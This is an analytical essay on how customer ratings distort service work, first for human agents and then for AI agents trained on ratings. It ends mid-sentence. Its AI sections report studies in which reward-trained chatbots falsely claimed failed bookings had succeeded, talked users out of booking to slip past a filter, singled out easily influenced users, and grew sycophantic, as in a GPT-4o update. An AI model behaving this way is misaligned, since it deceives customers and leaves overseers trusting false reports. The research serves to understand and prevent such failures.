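*How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality*, from the US think tank Brookings, describes how customer ratings now affect the schedules, earnings and careers of service workers, including some in virtual call centres. An agent whose pay depends on a score has good reason to raise it. She can serve customers better, though they reward only the improvements they notice, or she can find ways to raise the score without improving the service.

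### Paying for one task out of two

Most jobs combine several tasks, and an employer can often measure only some of them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed that paying for a measured task can draw effort away from the others. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

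Suppose a support agent has ten minutes per contact to divide between talking attentively with the customer and checking the diagnosis. Suppose also that each minute of talking adds 0.10 to the customer's rating, while each minute of checking adds only 0.02 but raises the chance that the fix holds by 4 percentage points.

| Minutes of talk | Minutes of checking | Added to the rating | Added to the chance that the fix holds |
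|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 points |
| 5 | 5 | 0.60 | 20 points |
| 0 | 10 | 0.20 | 40 points |

If the agent earns a bonus for ratings and cares only about money, she does best by talking for all ten minutes, however small the bonus is. Compared with splitting the time evenly between talking and checking, this raises her average rating by 0.40. Over 500 contacts a month, it also leaves 100 more customers with a fix that fails. If the company could also pay for lasting fixes, it would have to pay more than twice as much for each one as for a full rating point before checking earned her more than talking.

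Often the company cannot tell which fixes will last. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and do not mind how they divide it between tasks, so they will follow the employer's wishes. Once one task earns a bonus, they forgo extra pay whenever they spend time on the other. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract is therefore a fixed wage with no bonus.

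Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate this with a home builder, whose punctuality is easier to measure than his courtesy or helpful advice. A satisfaction survey adds a measure of courtesy but still leaves out whether the work is sound.

A bonus can make sense when the two tasks compete less directly. Their general formula is simplest if the rating measures talk without error and the agent still does some of both tasks:

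best bonus per minute of talk = value of a minute of talk − (value of a minute of checking × minutes of checking lost per extra minute of talk)

Suppose a minute of talk is worth £1 to the company and a minute of checking is worth £2. If each extra minute of talk displaces a quarter of a minute of checking, the best bonus is 1 − (2 × 0.25), or £0.50. If it displaces half a minute, the best bonus is zero. If it displaces more, the formula gives a negative bonus, meaning a penalty for high ratings, but agents could easily avoid it by being less pleasant.

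Talk can also make checking easier, because a customer who feels heard may mention that the connection fails only in the evening. When it does, the best bonus is more than £1. An agent with a strict time limit on calls is probably closer to the opposite case, where every minute of talk replaces a minute of checking.

### When a survey is profitable

Many agents check their diagnoses even when nobody pays them extra to. In *Learning from Service Experience Ratings*, Fay and Kozehgaran (2025) assume that agents do this out of altruism. In their mathematical model, a business decides whether to survey its customers and how to pay its employees. Each employee then divides effort between experience quality, such as friendliness, and credence quality, such as a sound repair. Finally, customers decide whether to come back.

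The survey covers only experience quality. It lets the business see how much effort employees put into the customer's experience and reward them for it. It also makes customers more aware of that effort. More customers leave satisfied and return, but the business pays for the survey and the extra effort.

Fay and Kozehgaran find that surveys raise profit when they are cheap to run, most customers appreciate attentive service, customers start with low expectations, and satisfied customers bring in a lot of future business. They recommend surveys for coffee shops and salons, where friendliness, speed and atmosphere are most of what the customer is buying.

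Even a free survey can lower profit if employees are already deeply motivated to do good technical work, because rewards for ratings may distract them from it. A business with very altruistic employees may therefore do better without a survey, although fewer of its customers may be satisfied because employees aren't rewarded for being attentive.

Another of their results is that, in expert services, ratings can become more useful to a business when its customers care more about credence quality, even though the survey does not measure it. Suppose customers return to a garage if they value its service at 10 or more, and a conscientious mechanic always supplies 4 units of repair quality. If each unit is worth 1 to customers, she must add 6 units of friendliness to bring them back. If each unit is worth 2, the repair is worth 8 and she needs to add only 2 units of friendliness, so the garage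 can bring customers back with a much smaller bonus.

These numbers are invented, and they assume that customers know or correctly trust that the repair was good. The example also assumes that the mechanic will keep doing careful repairs once she earns a bonus for friendliness, which Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument gives reason to doubt. Fay and Kozehgaran's model shows that ratings can help an expert service, but not how often they do. They also evaluate surveys by profit, which a garage can earn from satisfied customers who return even though their brakes were badly repaired.

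Fay and Kozehgaran advise businesses whose main value lies in technical work to aim for consistently decent ratings, such as 3 out of 5, rather than the top marks that car manufacturers have often sought.

### Asking for top marks

A car salesperson's pay, and potentially their job, may depend on getting perfect 10s from customers, according to Edmunds' *Why Car Salespeople Beg for Top Customer Survey Scores*. TrueDelta's *Automobile Dealer Sales Experience Survey Survey* (2007) gives some idea of how salespeople respond. The car-information website asked its panel members in the United States and Canada what the dealer had said about the manufacturer's survey when they bought a new car. It received 1,728 responses, and buyers could choose more than one answer.

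| What the salesperson or manager did | Share of buyers |
|---|---|
| Asked to fix any problems instead of having them reported | 36% |
| Asked for perfect scores, without begging | 28% |
| Said a bonus depended on perfect scores | 9% |
| Begged for perfect scores | 8% |
| Offered a gift for cooperating | 2% |
| Asked the buyer to fill in the survey while they watched | 2% |

In TrueDelta's survey, about 45% of buyers reported an attempt to influence their answers. The most common request may have helped some of them, if the dealer did fix the problem. About 12% of buyers admitted giving higher scores as a result, while around 3% gave lower ones. TrueDelta is probably right that some others were influenced without realising or admitting it. The panel was not a random sample and was 93% male.

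The pressure varied a lot between brands. Of the Hyundai buyers, 24% said they had raised their scores, compared with one of the 42 Chrysler buyers. These groups are small, but if dealers within one brand differ as much, a manufacturer that ranks its dealers by score is partly ranking them by how hard they press customers.

A much larger study by the market research company J.D. Power found less coaching. According to *Dealers Lose When Influencing Satisfaction Surveys* (2004), a report in the trade magazine F&I and Showroom, 6% of 97,000 new-vehicle buyers said they were influenced. The study covered dealers' service departments, not sales, and saying you were influenced is a stronger claim than saying a salesperson tried to influence you. The share doubled to 12% when the service had gone wrong, so dealers seem to have coached customers most when an honest answer would have hurt the dealer.

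Customers who reported coaching gave an average satisfaction score of 795 out of 1,000, 72 points below the others. The magazine concludes that coaching doesn't work. But these scores come from J.D. Power's own study, so they don't show how the same customers answered the survey the dealer cared about. Bad service also led to more coaching, which would explain part of the gap.

*The Effect of Requests for Positive Evaluations on Customer Satisfaction Ratings* avoids that second problem with an experiment, which found that customers asked for a positive evaluation reported lower satisfaction than those who were not. The averages were 6.82 and 7.23 on a nine-point scale, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2014). Participants only imagined the encounter, though, and a real customer may find it harder to disappoint a salesperson who has just mentioned losing a bonus. One car buyer told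 TrueDelta that "the good scores were given out of pity more than anything else", so begging can raise the score even when it leaves the customer less satisfied.

Evidence of this kind is scarcer for call centres. In a poll of 625 Americans by the software company Callvu, more than half said that a company had pressed them to rate its service better than it deserved. More than 40% had heard that an employee would "suffer consequences" without a top rating, according to SalesTech Star's *Salespeople and Customer-Service Reps Are Pressing Consumers to Give High Satisfaction Ratings*. The poll asked about people's experience in general, so its figures should be much higher than those for a single car purchase. Callvu also has an interest in the result, because it sells digital alternatives to speaking with an agent.

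Customers may inflate ratings even if nobody asks them to. According to Quartz's *Good luck leaving your Uber driver less than five stars*, the economists John Horton and Apostolos Filippas and the businessman Joseph Golden argue that people avoid leaving bad reviews because they feel guilty about harming a worker or fear retaliation. Average ratings on the freelancing platform oDesk rose by one star over seven years, according to *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024). Freelancers may have improved in that time, but probably not enough to explain the whole increase.

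Rating staff too generously out of kindness may harm later customers. In an experiment described in *Third-Party Reviews and Quality Provision*, when raters and service providers knew each other's identities, the raters often gave ratings that were too high, even though they earned less money by doing so. The providers chose to deliver low quality. Workers have little reason to provide good service if they expect a 5 regardless.

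### Choosing customers and cases

An agent can also raise a score by keeping the survey from unhappy customers. In American Banker's *When bankers lobby customers for praise, customer service loses*, a columnist describes buying a car from a salesperson who explained that any mark below 10 would reduce their pay, but an unanswered survey would not. The columnist, who was mostly happy with the purchase, did not answer.

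This is one person's anecdote, but an example shows why the tactic is tempting. Suppose an agent serves 100 callers, 70 of them satisfied, and 20% of those offered a survey answer it. If she offers it to everyone, 14 satisfied and 6 dissatisfied callers answer, and she scores 70%. If she deliberately doesn't offer it to 20 of the dissatisfied callers, only 2 dissatisfied callers answer, and she scores 14 ÷ 16, or 87.5%. The response rate among invited callers is still 20%, so a manager would notice only by comparing the number of invitations with the number of calls.

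Jay Minnucci, a contact centre consultant, writes in Contact Center Pipeline's *Survey Erosion* that agents are unlikely to offer the survey after a bad call. He says managers do something similar when they send surveys only to customers whose cases are resolved. He gives no figures. The survey company Medallia advises its clients to check whether agents send surveys only to callers who had a good experience (*Best practices for avoiding agent intervention in voice surveys*).

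Avoiding difficult customers has much the same effect. In Toister Solutions' *An Egregious Case of Survey Begging*, the consultant Jeff Toister describes a company with one technical support team for easy requests and another for complicated ones. Agents on the easy-request team learned to transfer upset customers to the other team to avoid a bad rating. According to CustomerThink, agents who choose from a shared list of cases tend to pick the easy ones because they have to meet minimum satisfaction scores and quotas for closed cases. Both accounts are plausible, but neither shows how common the behaviour is.

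Suppose two equally skilled agents each satisfy 90% of customers with easy problems and 60% of those with hard ones. One takes 80 easy cases and 20 hard ones, and scores 84%. The other is left with 20 easy cases and 80 hard ones, and scores 66%. The company's overall score is 75%, the same as if each agent had taken 50 easy cases and 50 hard ones, but the first agent looks far better than the second.

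Picking easy cases first may also hurt an agent's performance. *What's in a Queue?* (2026), which is about workers who must complete every job but can choose the order, cites earlier research suggesting this and proposes two possible reasons. Weaker or more easily distracted workers may be the ones who pick easy jobs, or putting off hard jobs may itself do harm, for example by letting fatigue build up or taking time to browse the queue. In a support queue, customers with the hardest problems would also wait longest.

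Agents can also raise their ratings by spending the company's money. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Are Nonfinancial Metrics Good Leading Indicators of Future Financial Performance?* mentions the risk that employees will give away products or services to meet satisfaction goals. The agent who wrongly credited a customer £15 would do well under such a goal, much as doctors can get higher star ratings by prescribing antibiotics.

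### Why organisations keep the ratings

Managers hear very few of their agents' calls, so an agent who sighs at elderly customers or leaves people on hold while he chats to a colleague could go unnoticed for months if nobody asked the customers. They don't need technical knowledge to report that he was rude.

The best evidence that such ratings can improve service comes from Uber. *How Uber Steers Its Drivers Toward Better Performance* (Savchuk, 2025) describes a study of about 6.9 million rides in Chicago by the economists Susan Athey, Juan Camilo Castillo and Bharat Chandar. They used data from drivers' phones to measure driving independently of passengers' opinions. Passengers tended to give higher ratings when the driver kept a steady speed, seldom braked suddenly and did not handle the phone.

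After Uber warned drivers with low ratings that they might lose access to the platform, the drivers drove more steadily, used their phones less and took more efficient routes. They continued to drive better after Uber told them they were no longer at risk. The drivers whom Uber removed for consistently low ratings were significantly worse than average, so the ratings reflected bad driving, not just unfriendliness.

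Uber's passengers, however, can feel a sudden stop and see a phone in the driver's hand. The study is strong evidence that ratings can improve the parts of a service that customers notice, but it provides little evidence on whether they can improve an agent's diagnosis of a fault. Drivers also improved when they received better information about their own driving. This information came from their phones, not from passengers, and it helped low-performing drivers most in the randomised experiment reported in *Service Quality on Online Platforms*.

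Removing ratings from appraisals could also make matters worse if the remaining measure is the number of calls an agent handles. An agent paid per call has a reason to rush both the conversation and the checking. *Customer Satisfaction Incentives* makes a related case for paying employees partly by satisfaction, because employees often think less far ahead than the firm and customers' reactions can reveal whether they are neglecting work that brings later benefits. Satisfaction works well for this purpose when customers can recognise that work, but less well for work such as a check they never hear about.

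The same analysis finds that the weight a firm gives to satisfaction should depend on how precisely the firm can measure it. A month's ratings are usually too few to measure an individual agent precisely. ICMI's *Survey Results Should Not be an Agent Incentive* adds that even the best agents may miss out on incentives because of shipping delays or faulty products. A five-point difference between two agents in one month is therefore a poor reason to pay them differently, though a run of complaints about one agent's rudeness does justify listening to his calls.

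## What happens when the score becomes the reward for a conversational AI?

Training an AI agent on customer ratings raises the same problem as paying a person for only one of two tasks, since the other task may be neglected. A human agent whose bonus depends on ratings may still check a diagnosis carefully because she takes pride in her work. But an AI agent's habits come only from earlier training, and further training can change them. The company can also apply that change to every customer contact overnight.

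### From a rating to a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the RLHF Book, an online textbook, divides into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow users' requests. They collect people's judgments of its replies and train a separate reward model to predict those judgments. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce more replies that the reward model scores highly.

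Developers need the reward model because customers rate few replies, and nobody has rated the new ones that the system writes during training. Suppose a broadband company has ratings for 10,000 calls about dropped connections. Calls average 4.6 when the agent restarted the router and 3.9 when the agent booked an engineer. A reward model trained on these ratings will tend to predict a higher score for a restart, so an AI agent trained with it will suggest restarts more often. If customers gave their ratings before the connections failed again, the ratings don't reflect those failures, so training on them won't discourage this advice.

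### When unhappy customers leave without rating

Developers must also decide what to do with conversations that have no rating. Suppose satisfied customers rate a contact 4.5 and answer the survey 20% of the time, while dissatisfied ones rate it 1.5 and answer 5% of the time. An AI agent that satisfies 80 of every 100 customers collects 16 ratings of 4.5 and one of 1.5:

average shown = (16 × 4.5 + 1 × 1.5) ÷ 17 = 4.32

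true average = 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 3.9

Another version satisfies only 50 of every 100 customers, but its unhappy customers all leave without rating it, perhaps because it keeps asking for details until they give up. Its ten ratings are all 4.5, although the true average across all 100 customers is 3.0. A developer who rewards the average rating would train the system to become worse.

The worse version scores higher only because it changes who answers. If 5% of its unhappy customers still gave a rating, its score would be 3.9, below the better version's. Its score is higher only when fewer than 1.25% of them give a rating.

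The developer could instead count silence as a failure and reward the share of all conversations that earn a high rating. Or it could count silence as a success, as with the AI agent Fin's "assumed resolutions" in Intercom's *Was that helpful?* (2025).

| How the developer treats silence | Agent that satisfies 80% | Agent that satisfies 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it (average rating) | 4.32 | 4.50 |
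| Counts it as failure (share with a high rating) | 16% | 10% |
| Counts it as success (share without a low rating) | 99% | 100% |

Counting non-responses as failures ranks the agents correctly here, but it also rewards anything that gets satisfied customers to respond. If the worse agent persuaded 40% of its satisfied customers to rate it, it would earn 20 high ratings per 100 conversations and rank above the better one again.

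### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on real users in which a message that got no reaction counted as a failure. The reaction was the heart-shaped "love" that people can give to messages from Meta AI, a general-purpose chatbot. About 0.1% of its messages get one. The researchers used a million examples to train a reward model that predicts whether a message will get a heart, and then trained three versions of a chatbot. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from users.

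| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often use a heart to close a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The most heavily trained version overused phrases like "bye, sending love!" and repeatedly said goodbye when a user typed gibberish.

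But goodbyes probably explain little of the increase in hearts. The heaviest training added about 28 hearts per 100,000 messages. If goodbyes still received hearts at twice the average rate, the extra goodbyes would account for only about 2 of those 28. Most of the rest presumably came from the chatbot's more cheerful tone. The biggest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, so a broadband help desk might see a smaller effect.

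Two other findings would matter more to a help desk. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and agents need those questions to diagnose problems, such as a connection that fails only in the evening. The reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. An AI agent trained this way could become less willing to tell a customer that the refund period has ended.

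### Vouchers for late food

*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to customer support. The researchers, who work at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, trained AI agents to handle complaints about late, damaged or incorrect food orders. A language model played the customer, with personalities drawn from real support conversations, and gave a satisfaction score at the end. A language model also scored each of the agent's replies against rules for good conduct. The agent could offer a voucher, but the researchers wanted it to do so in fewer than 30% of conversations.

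When the reward included satisfaction and conduct but not cost, the agent issued vouchers in 38.8% of conversations. Adding a voucher penalty that rose when the agent went over the limit and fell when it stayed under reduced the rate to 30.8%.

Gao and colleagues conclude that without the penalty, the agent raised satisfaction by giving out too much compensation. Their results for the smaller of two agents, on the harder set of customers, only partly support this:

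| Version of the agent | Conversations with a voucher | Satisfaction (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.5% | 2.13 |
| Trained to imitate good past conversations | 41.7% | 2.00 |
| Rewarded for conduct | 41.2% | 2.42 |
| Rewarded for conduct and satisfaction | 38.8% | 2.60 |
| Same, with a fixed voucher penalty | 24.6% | 2.52 |
| Same, with an adjustable voucher penalty | 30.8% | 2.74 |

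Adding satisfaction to the reward did not make the agent more generous, and the version with the adjustable penalty satisfied customers more while giving away less. The untrained agent was by far the most generous, but its customers were among the least satisfied. The experiment is better evidence for the narrower claim that a satisfaction reward does not penalize an agent for exceeding a budget. The customers were also simulated, and real customers, who can spend the voucher, might value it more.

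### The booking that failed

An older experiment shows how a reward can favour a false answer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to play the users of several kinds of chatbot. In one case, the user asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking software returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot admitted the error.

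After a few rounds of training on this feedback, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations, it asked for more details as if it had not yet tried to book, or discouraged the user from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

As on the broadband call, the customer judges the contact before the problem comes to light.

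Williams and colleagues then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking case, this stopped the chatbot from learning to claim falsely that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect. Adding ordinary safety training data didn't help much in their tests on a therapy-style chatbot, even when it made up three-quarters of the total.

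Even when only 2% of the simulated users were easy to influence, training taught the therapy-style chatbot to encourage harmful behaviour in those users, while it behaved properly with almost everyone else. A company that checked a small random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem.

The results show that a system can learn from ratings to hide a failure when the customer cannot see it. They don't show how often a current AI agent would lie to a real customer, because the main experiments used Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and a false answer could improve the feedback from every simulated user in the booking case.

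### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when training on a reward makes a system more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Suppose a customer wrongly blames her router. The system could write many different replies, some agreeing with her and some correcting her. In an idealised form of RLHF, each reply's probability changes as follows:

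new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

Here e is about 2.718, β measures how strongly the developer trains for reward, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. If every agreeing reply earns one reward and every correction earns another, the rule becomes simpler:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

The reward gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting. In the earlier example of two agents whose ranking reversed after a week, mistaken customers rated agreement 4.7 and correction 3.6 at closing, a gap of 1.1. If a system agrees with mistaken customers 30% of the time before training, training on these ratings will raise that to 56% with β at 1 and 79% with β at 2. If the developer instead uses the ratings from a week later, 1.5 for agreement and 4.6 for correction, training with β at 1 will cut agreement to 2%.

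In practice, some agreeing replies score higher than others. When training is light, only the averages matter:

change in agreement ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

Let p be the share of replies that agree with the user before training. Training changes this share by β times the covariance between agreement and reward, which is positive when agreeing replies tend to receive higher rewards. If β is 0.1, p is 30% and agreeing replies average 1.1 more reward than other replies, agreement rises by about 2.3 percentage points. If p is 1%, it rises by only about 0.1 points, so training has little to amplify in a system that almost never endorses a false belief.

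Heavy training can have the opposite effect from light training because the exponential gives the highest rewards so much weight. Suppose every correction scores 3, one in ten agreeing replies scores 5, and the other nine score 2. Agreeing replies then average 2.3, and light training (β = 0.2) reduces agreement from 30% to about 28%. Heavy training (β = 2) raises it to 71%, nearly all of it from the few replies that score 5. A developer who checked the system only after light training would conclude that the reward was safe.

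The researchers tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the system's reply. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several replies and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies increased agreement on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher on average, and reduced it on the rest.

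Those reward models learned from people's choices between pairs of replies, not from satisfaction surveys. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when people judge answers to their own questions, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer a reply that shares it. Customers answering a survey are always judging answers to their own questions.

### How much people prefer agreement

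A later study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), found that the preference for agreeable replies is weaker than the theory might suggest. In three large collections of human choices between replies, people picked the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for example when the user's factual claim was true.

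Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from different models, was partly an exception. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a collection that researchers designed to capture diverse values. Support customers are probably more like the people on Chatbot Arena, who were real users choosing the reply they liked. The preference for agreement in Chatbot Arena was also about twice as strong when more was at stake (16.3 points against 7.8), which is a reason to be careful with ratings of billing disputes.

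Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even a preference for appropriate agreement can cause trouble. Suppose most customers who say a company charged them twice are right. A reward model may learn from their ratings to score agreement highly, and then do so even when a customer is wrong.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

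The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also acknowledges that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable replies and probably amplified the problem. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the mistake to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

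Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests had generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy then, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users.

Trials like this one measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so the company was judging the update partly by the same kind of signal it had used to train it. If users reward flattery, both the training and the trial will favour it. A support company would make the same mistake if it trained an AI agent on CSAT and then used CSAT to decide whether the training had worked.

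This is strong evidence that a company can release a sycophantic system to a very large number of people even when user feedback looks good. It is weaker evidence that the ratings caused the sycophancy, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. The company called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a test that separated the effects of these changes.

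### Whose feedback trained these systems

None of these cases involved real support customers rating an AI agent in a post-interaction survey.

| Source | Who gave the feedback | What training rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Simulated delivery customers | Satisfaction and conduct, usually with a voucher penalty |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users, some of them booking travel | Positive feedback |
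| Han and colleagues | Real users of a general chatbot | Predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety |
| OpenAI | Real users of a general chatbot | Thumbs up or down, among other signals |

Intercom comes closer because its AI agent, Fin, serves real support customers. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026) reports that nearly all of Fin's English chat and email conversations now run on Apex, a model the company trained itself. According to VentureBeat, Intercom trained it with reinforcement learning on real resolution outcomes, not satisfaction scores.

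How much training on resolutions differs from training on ratings depends on what counts as a resolution. Intercom counts a resolution as confirmed when the customer says Fin's answer helped, and considers this more valuable than an assumed one. According to Fin's website, Apex 2.0 achieves 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than the previous version and 16.5% fewer hallucinations (statements the model has made up). The broadband customer would have confirmed her resolution before she hung up, so confirmed resolutions can share the survey's main weakness.

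Intercom also compares models by customer satisfaction in live tests, according to OpenAI. This is a way to choose between finished models rather than train one, but if customers give higher ratings to models that agree with them, a company that repeatedly keeps the best-rated model will still end up with a more agreeable one.

No company discussed here has described training an AI agent on live CSAT scores. Other companies may be doing so privately, since they have little reason to tell competitors what they reward. One alternative is to reward statements backed by company records, as in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026).

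### Combining ratings with other rewards

The case for using ratings is that they contain information developers would struggle to get elsewhere. OpenAI still considers thumbs ratings to be often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. An AI agent that misunderstands a question, repeats itself or ignores what the customer just typed will get low scores, and training on those scores should make such failures rarer.

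Han and colleagues also found that people who gave hearts to a larger share of messages on their first day were more likely to be using Meta's chatbot the following week. An extra 10 percentage points went with 8% higher odds of still being active. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained on hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. The reward model was therefore very good at predicting how much people would like the chatbot's replies, but its score doesn't measure whether the replies are true.

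Some evidence suggests that training an agent partly on satisfaction can also improve its success at tasks. Gao and colleagues tested their larger agent on simulated retail, airline and telecoms tasks that it had not trained on. Its success rate rose from 44.7% to 47.4% in retail, from 16% to 28% for airlines and from 17.5% to 24.6% in telecoms. The reward also included conduct and cost, so satisfaction may not explain much of the improvement.

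A developer can also limit the influence of ratings by combining them with other rewards. In the router example, suppose the developer's other rewards favour correcting the customer by 0.9 points, while closing ratings favour agreeing with her by 1.1. Then:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × (w × 1.1 − 0.9))

where w is the weight on ratings. The system agrees 30% of the time before training, and β is 1.

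| Weight on ratings (w) | Agreement after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 23% |
| 1 | 34% |

At half weight, the ratings slow the improvement without reversing it, but at full weight, training leaves the system more sycophantic than it was at the start. OpenAI similarly explained that in the GPT-4o update, new rewards outweighed one that had limited sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. In the simple case where ratings are the only reward, the penalty equals the 1.1-point gap and agreement stays at 30%. This requires a reliable way to detect such replies, and the researchers warn that training may exploit the detector's mistakes.

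Meta's results suggest that a smaller weight does less damage. With a weight of 0.1, helpfulness fell much less than at 0.3, and the researchers did not see the repetitive goodbyes. They found this by trying several weights and inspecting the results, which is a practical approach for a support company too.

Other rewards can correct ratings only where they measure what customers miss. Meituan can count vouchers exactly, so penalizing them works well. But a helpfulness score based on the transcript of the broadband call would probably be high, because the transcript contains no sign of the damaged cable.

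## Can software that reads the transcript replace the survey?

Companies now sell software that uses a language model to read every conversation and predict the rating the customer would have given. Webex's *Overview of Auto CSAT* describes one such product, made by Cisco, and suggests using the predicted scores to identify training needs, choose calls for auditing and even route calls. Such software is attractive because it scores every contact, including those where the customer ignored the survey.

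Even a model that perfectly predicted each customer's rating would correct only one of the survey's biases, the one caused by who answers. The broadband customer would have given her call a 5, so the model would predict a 5 too.

### The Dimension Labs study

Hong and Potteiger tested this method on 8,880 support contacts that a consumer-goods firm handled in 30 days, some through an automated chat assistant and some by phone. They published the study for Dimension Labs, which sells this kind of software, and ran the analysis on its platform.

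GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, read one transcript at a time without seeing any rating. It estimated the customer's overall satisfaction on a scale of 1 to 5, giving more weight to how the customer seemed at the end. It also scored the agent, the outcome, the product and the customer's effort, and it could leave a score blank if the transcript had too little information.

Customers had rated 537 of the contacts, 432 of them through the chat window, and the model produced an overall score for 385 of those chats. The rank correlation between its scores and the customers' ratings was 0.65, where 1 means both put the chats in the same order and 0 means they were unrelated. The average error was almost zero, but only because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. The paper's counts imply that the model matched the customer's rating exactly in about 18% of the chats, and it was off by two points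 or more in 83 (22%).

Combining all five scores predicted customers' ratings no better than the overall score alone, and the agent and outcome scores had a correlation of 0.84. Good agents may get good outcomes, or the model may be showing something like the halo effect. The study does not show which explanation is right, so a manager cannot assume that the outcome score is unaffected by the agent's charm.

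### Removing the disagreements

Hong and Potteiger also report a correlation of 0.811 after removing contacts where the model's and the customer's scores differed by three points or more, and 0.914 after removing those where they differed by two or more. Removing the largest errors will make almost any method look good. For comparison, the second row below shows what happens if a computer picks both scores at random from 1 to 5.

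| | All contacts | Without gaps of 3 or more | Without gaps of 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and customers | 0.65 | 0.811 | 0.914 |
| Two random numbers | 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The model's 0.65 shows that it is clearly better than chance, and trimming removes far more of the random numbers' contacts (48% in the last column). But two unrelated numbers can reach 0.83 this way, so a high correlation after trimming is not evidence of accuracy. A company using the software also could not do the trimming, because it would need the customer's rating to know which contacts to remove. Hong and Potteiger themselves say the higher figures are not a validated improvement.

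### The 83 largest disagreements

The more useful part of the study is what Hong and Potteiger found when they read all 83 chats.

| What they found in the transcript | Chats | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Problem unresolved, but the customer valued being heard or passed on | 29 | Too low |
| Polished conversation, but the customer's task was not done | 23 | Too high |
| The assistant misunderstood or misdirected the customer | 13 | Mostly too high |
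| Trouble with the product or a process, such as a failed verification code | 8 | Too low |
| Rating seemed to contradict the conversation | 6 | Mixed |
| Too little text to judge | 4 | Mixed |

One customer asked where to buy a 1.8 kg pack, and the assistant kept offering guidance instead of naming a shop. The model predicted a rating of 4, but the customer gave a 1. In these 23 chats, the model overestimated satisfaction because the assistant was fluent and courteous, while the customers knew they still didn't have what they came for.

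In the 29 unresolved chats, the model's predicted ratings were arguably a better measure of resolution than the customers' own ratings. In one, a customer reported that a large bag was missing from a delivery, and the assistant couldn't fix this but recorded the details. The model predicted a 2 and the customer gave a 5. The 2 was badly wrong as a prediction of the rating, but it was closer than the 5 to describing whether the problem had been solved.

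Hong and Potteiger suggest giving more weight to the agent score when a chat ends in a handover, since that score was often close to the customer's rating. This would probably raise the correlation, but the overall score would then be a worse measure of whether anyone found the missing bag. An organisation that wants to know whether customers got the right help should not choose its software by how well it predicts ratings. Software that predicts ratings more accurately also reproduces customers' biases more closely, and its remaining errors include its own bias towards polished conversations. An AI agent trained on such scores could learn to sound as if it had finished the job even when it hadn't.

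The categories are somewhat loose because Hong and Potteiger looked for explanations after they knew the two scores disagreed. Some ratings have no good explanation. One customer called the assistant "very helpful", gave it a 1, and said they had just wanted to press something.

### The customers who gave no rating

The averages mentioned earlier, 3.62 for the 537 rated contacts and 2.91 for the 8,343 unrated ones, are both the model's predictions. The paper also gives 2.91 as the average for all contacts, but its own numbers imply a slightly higher one:

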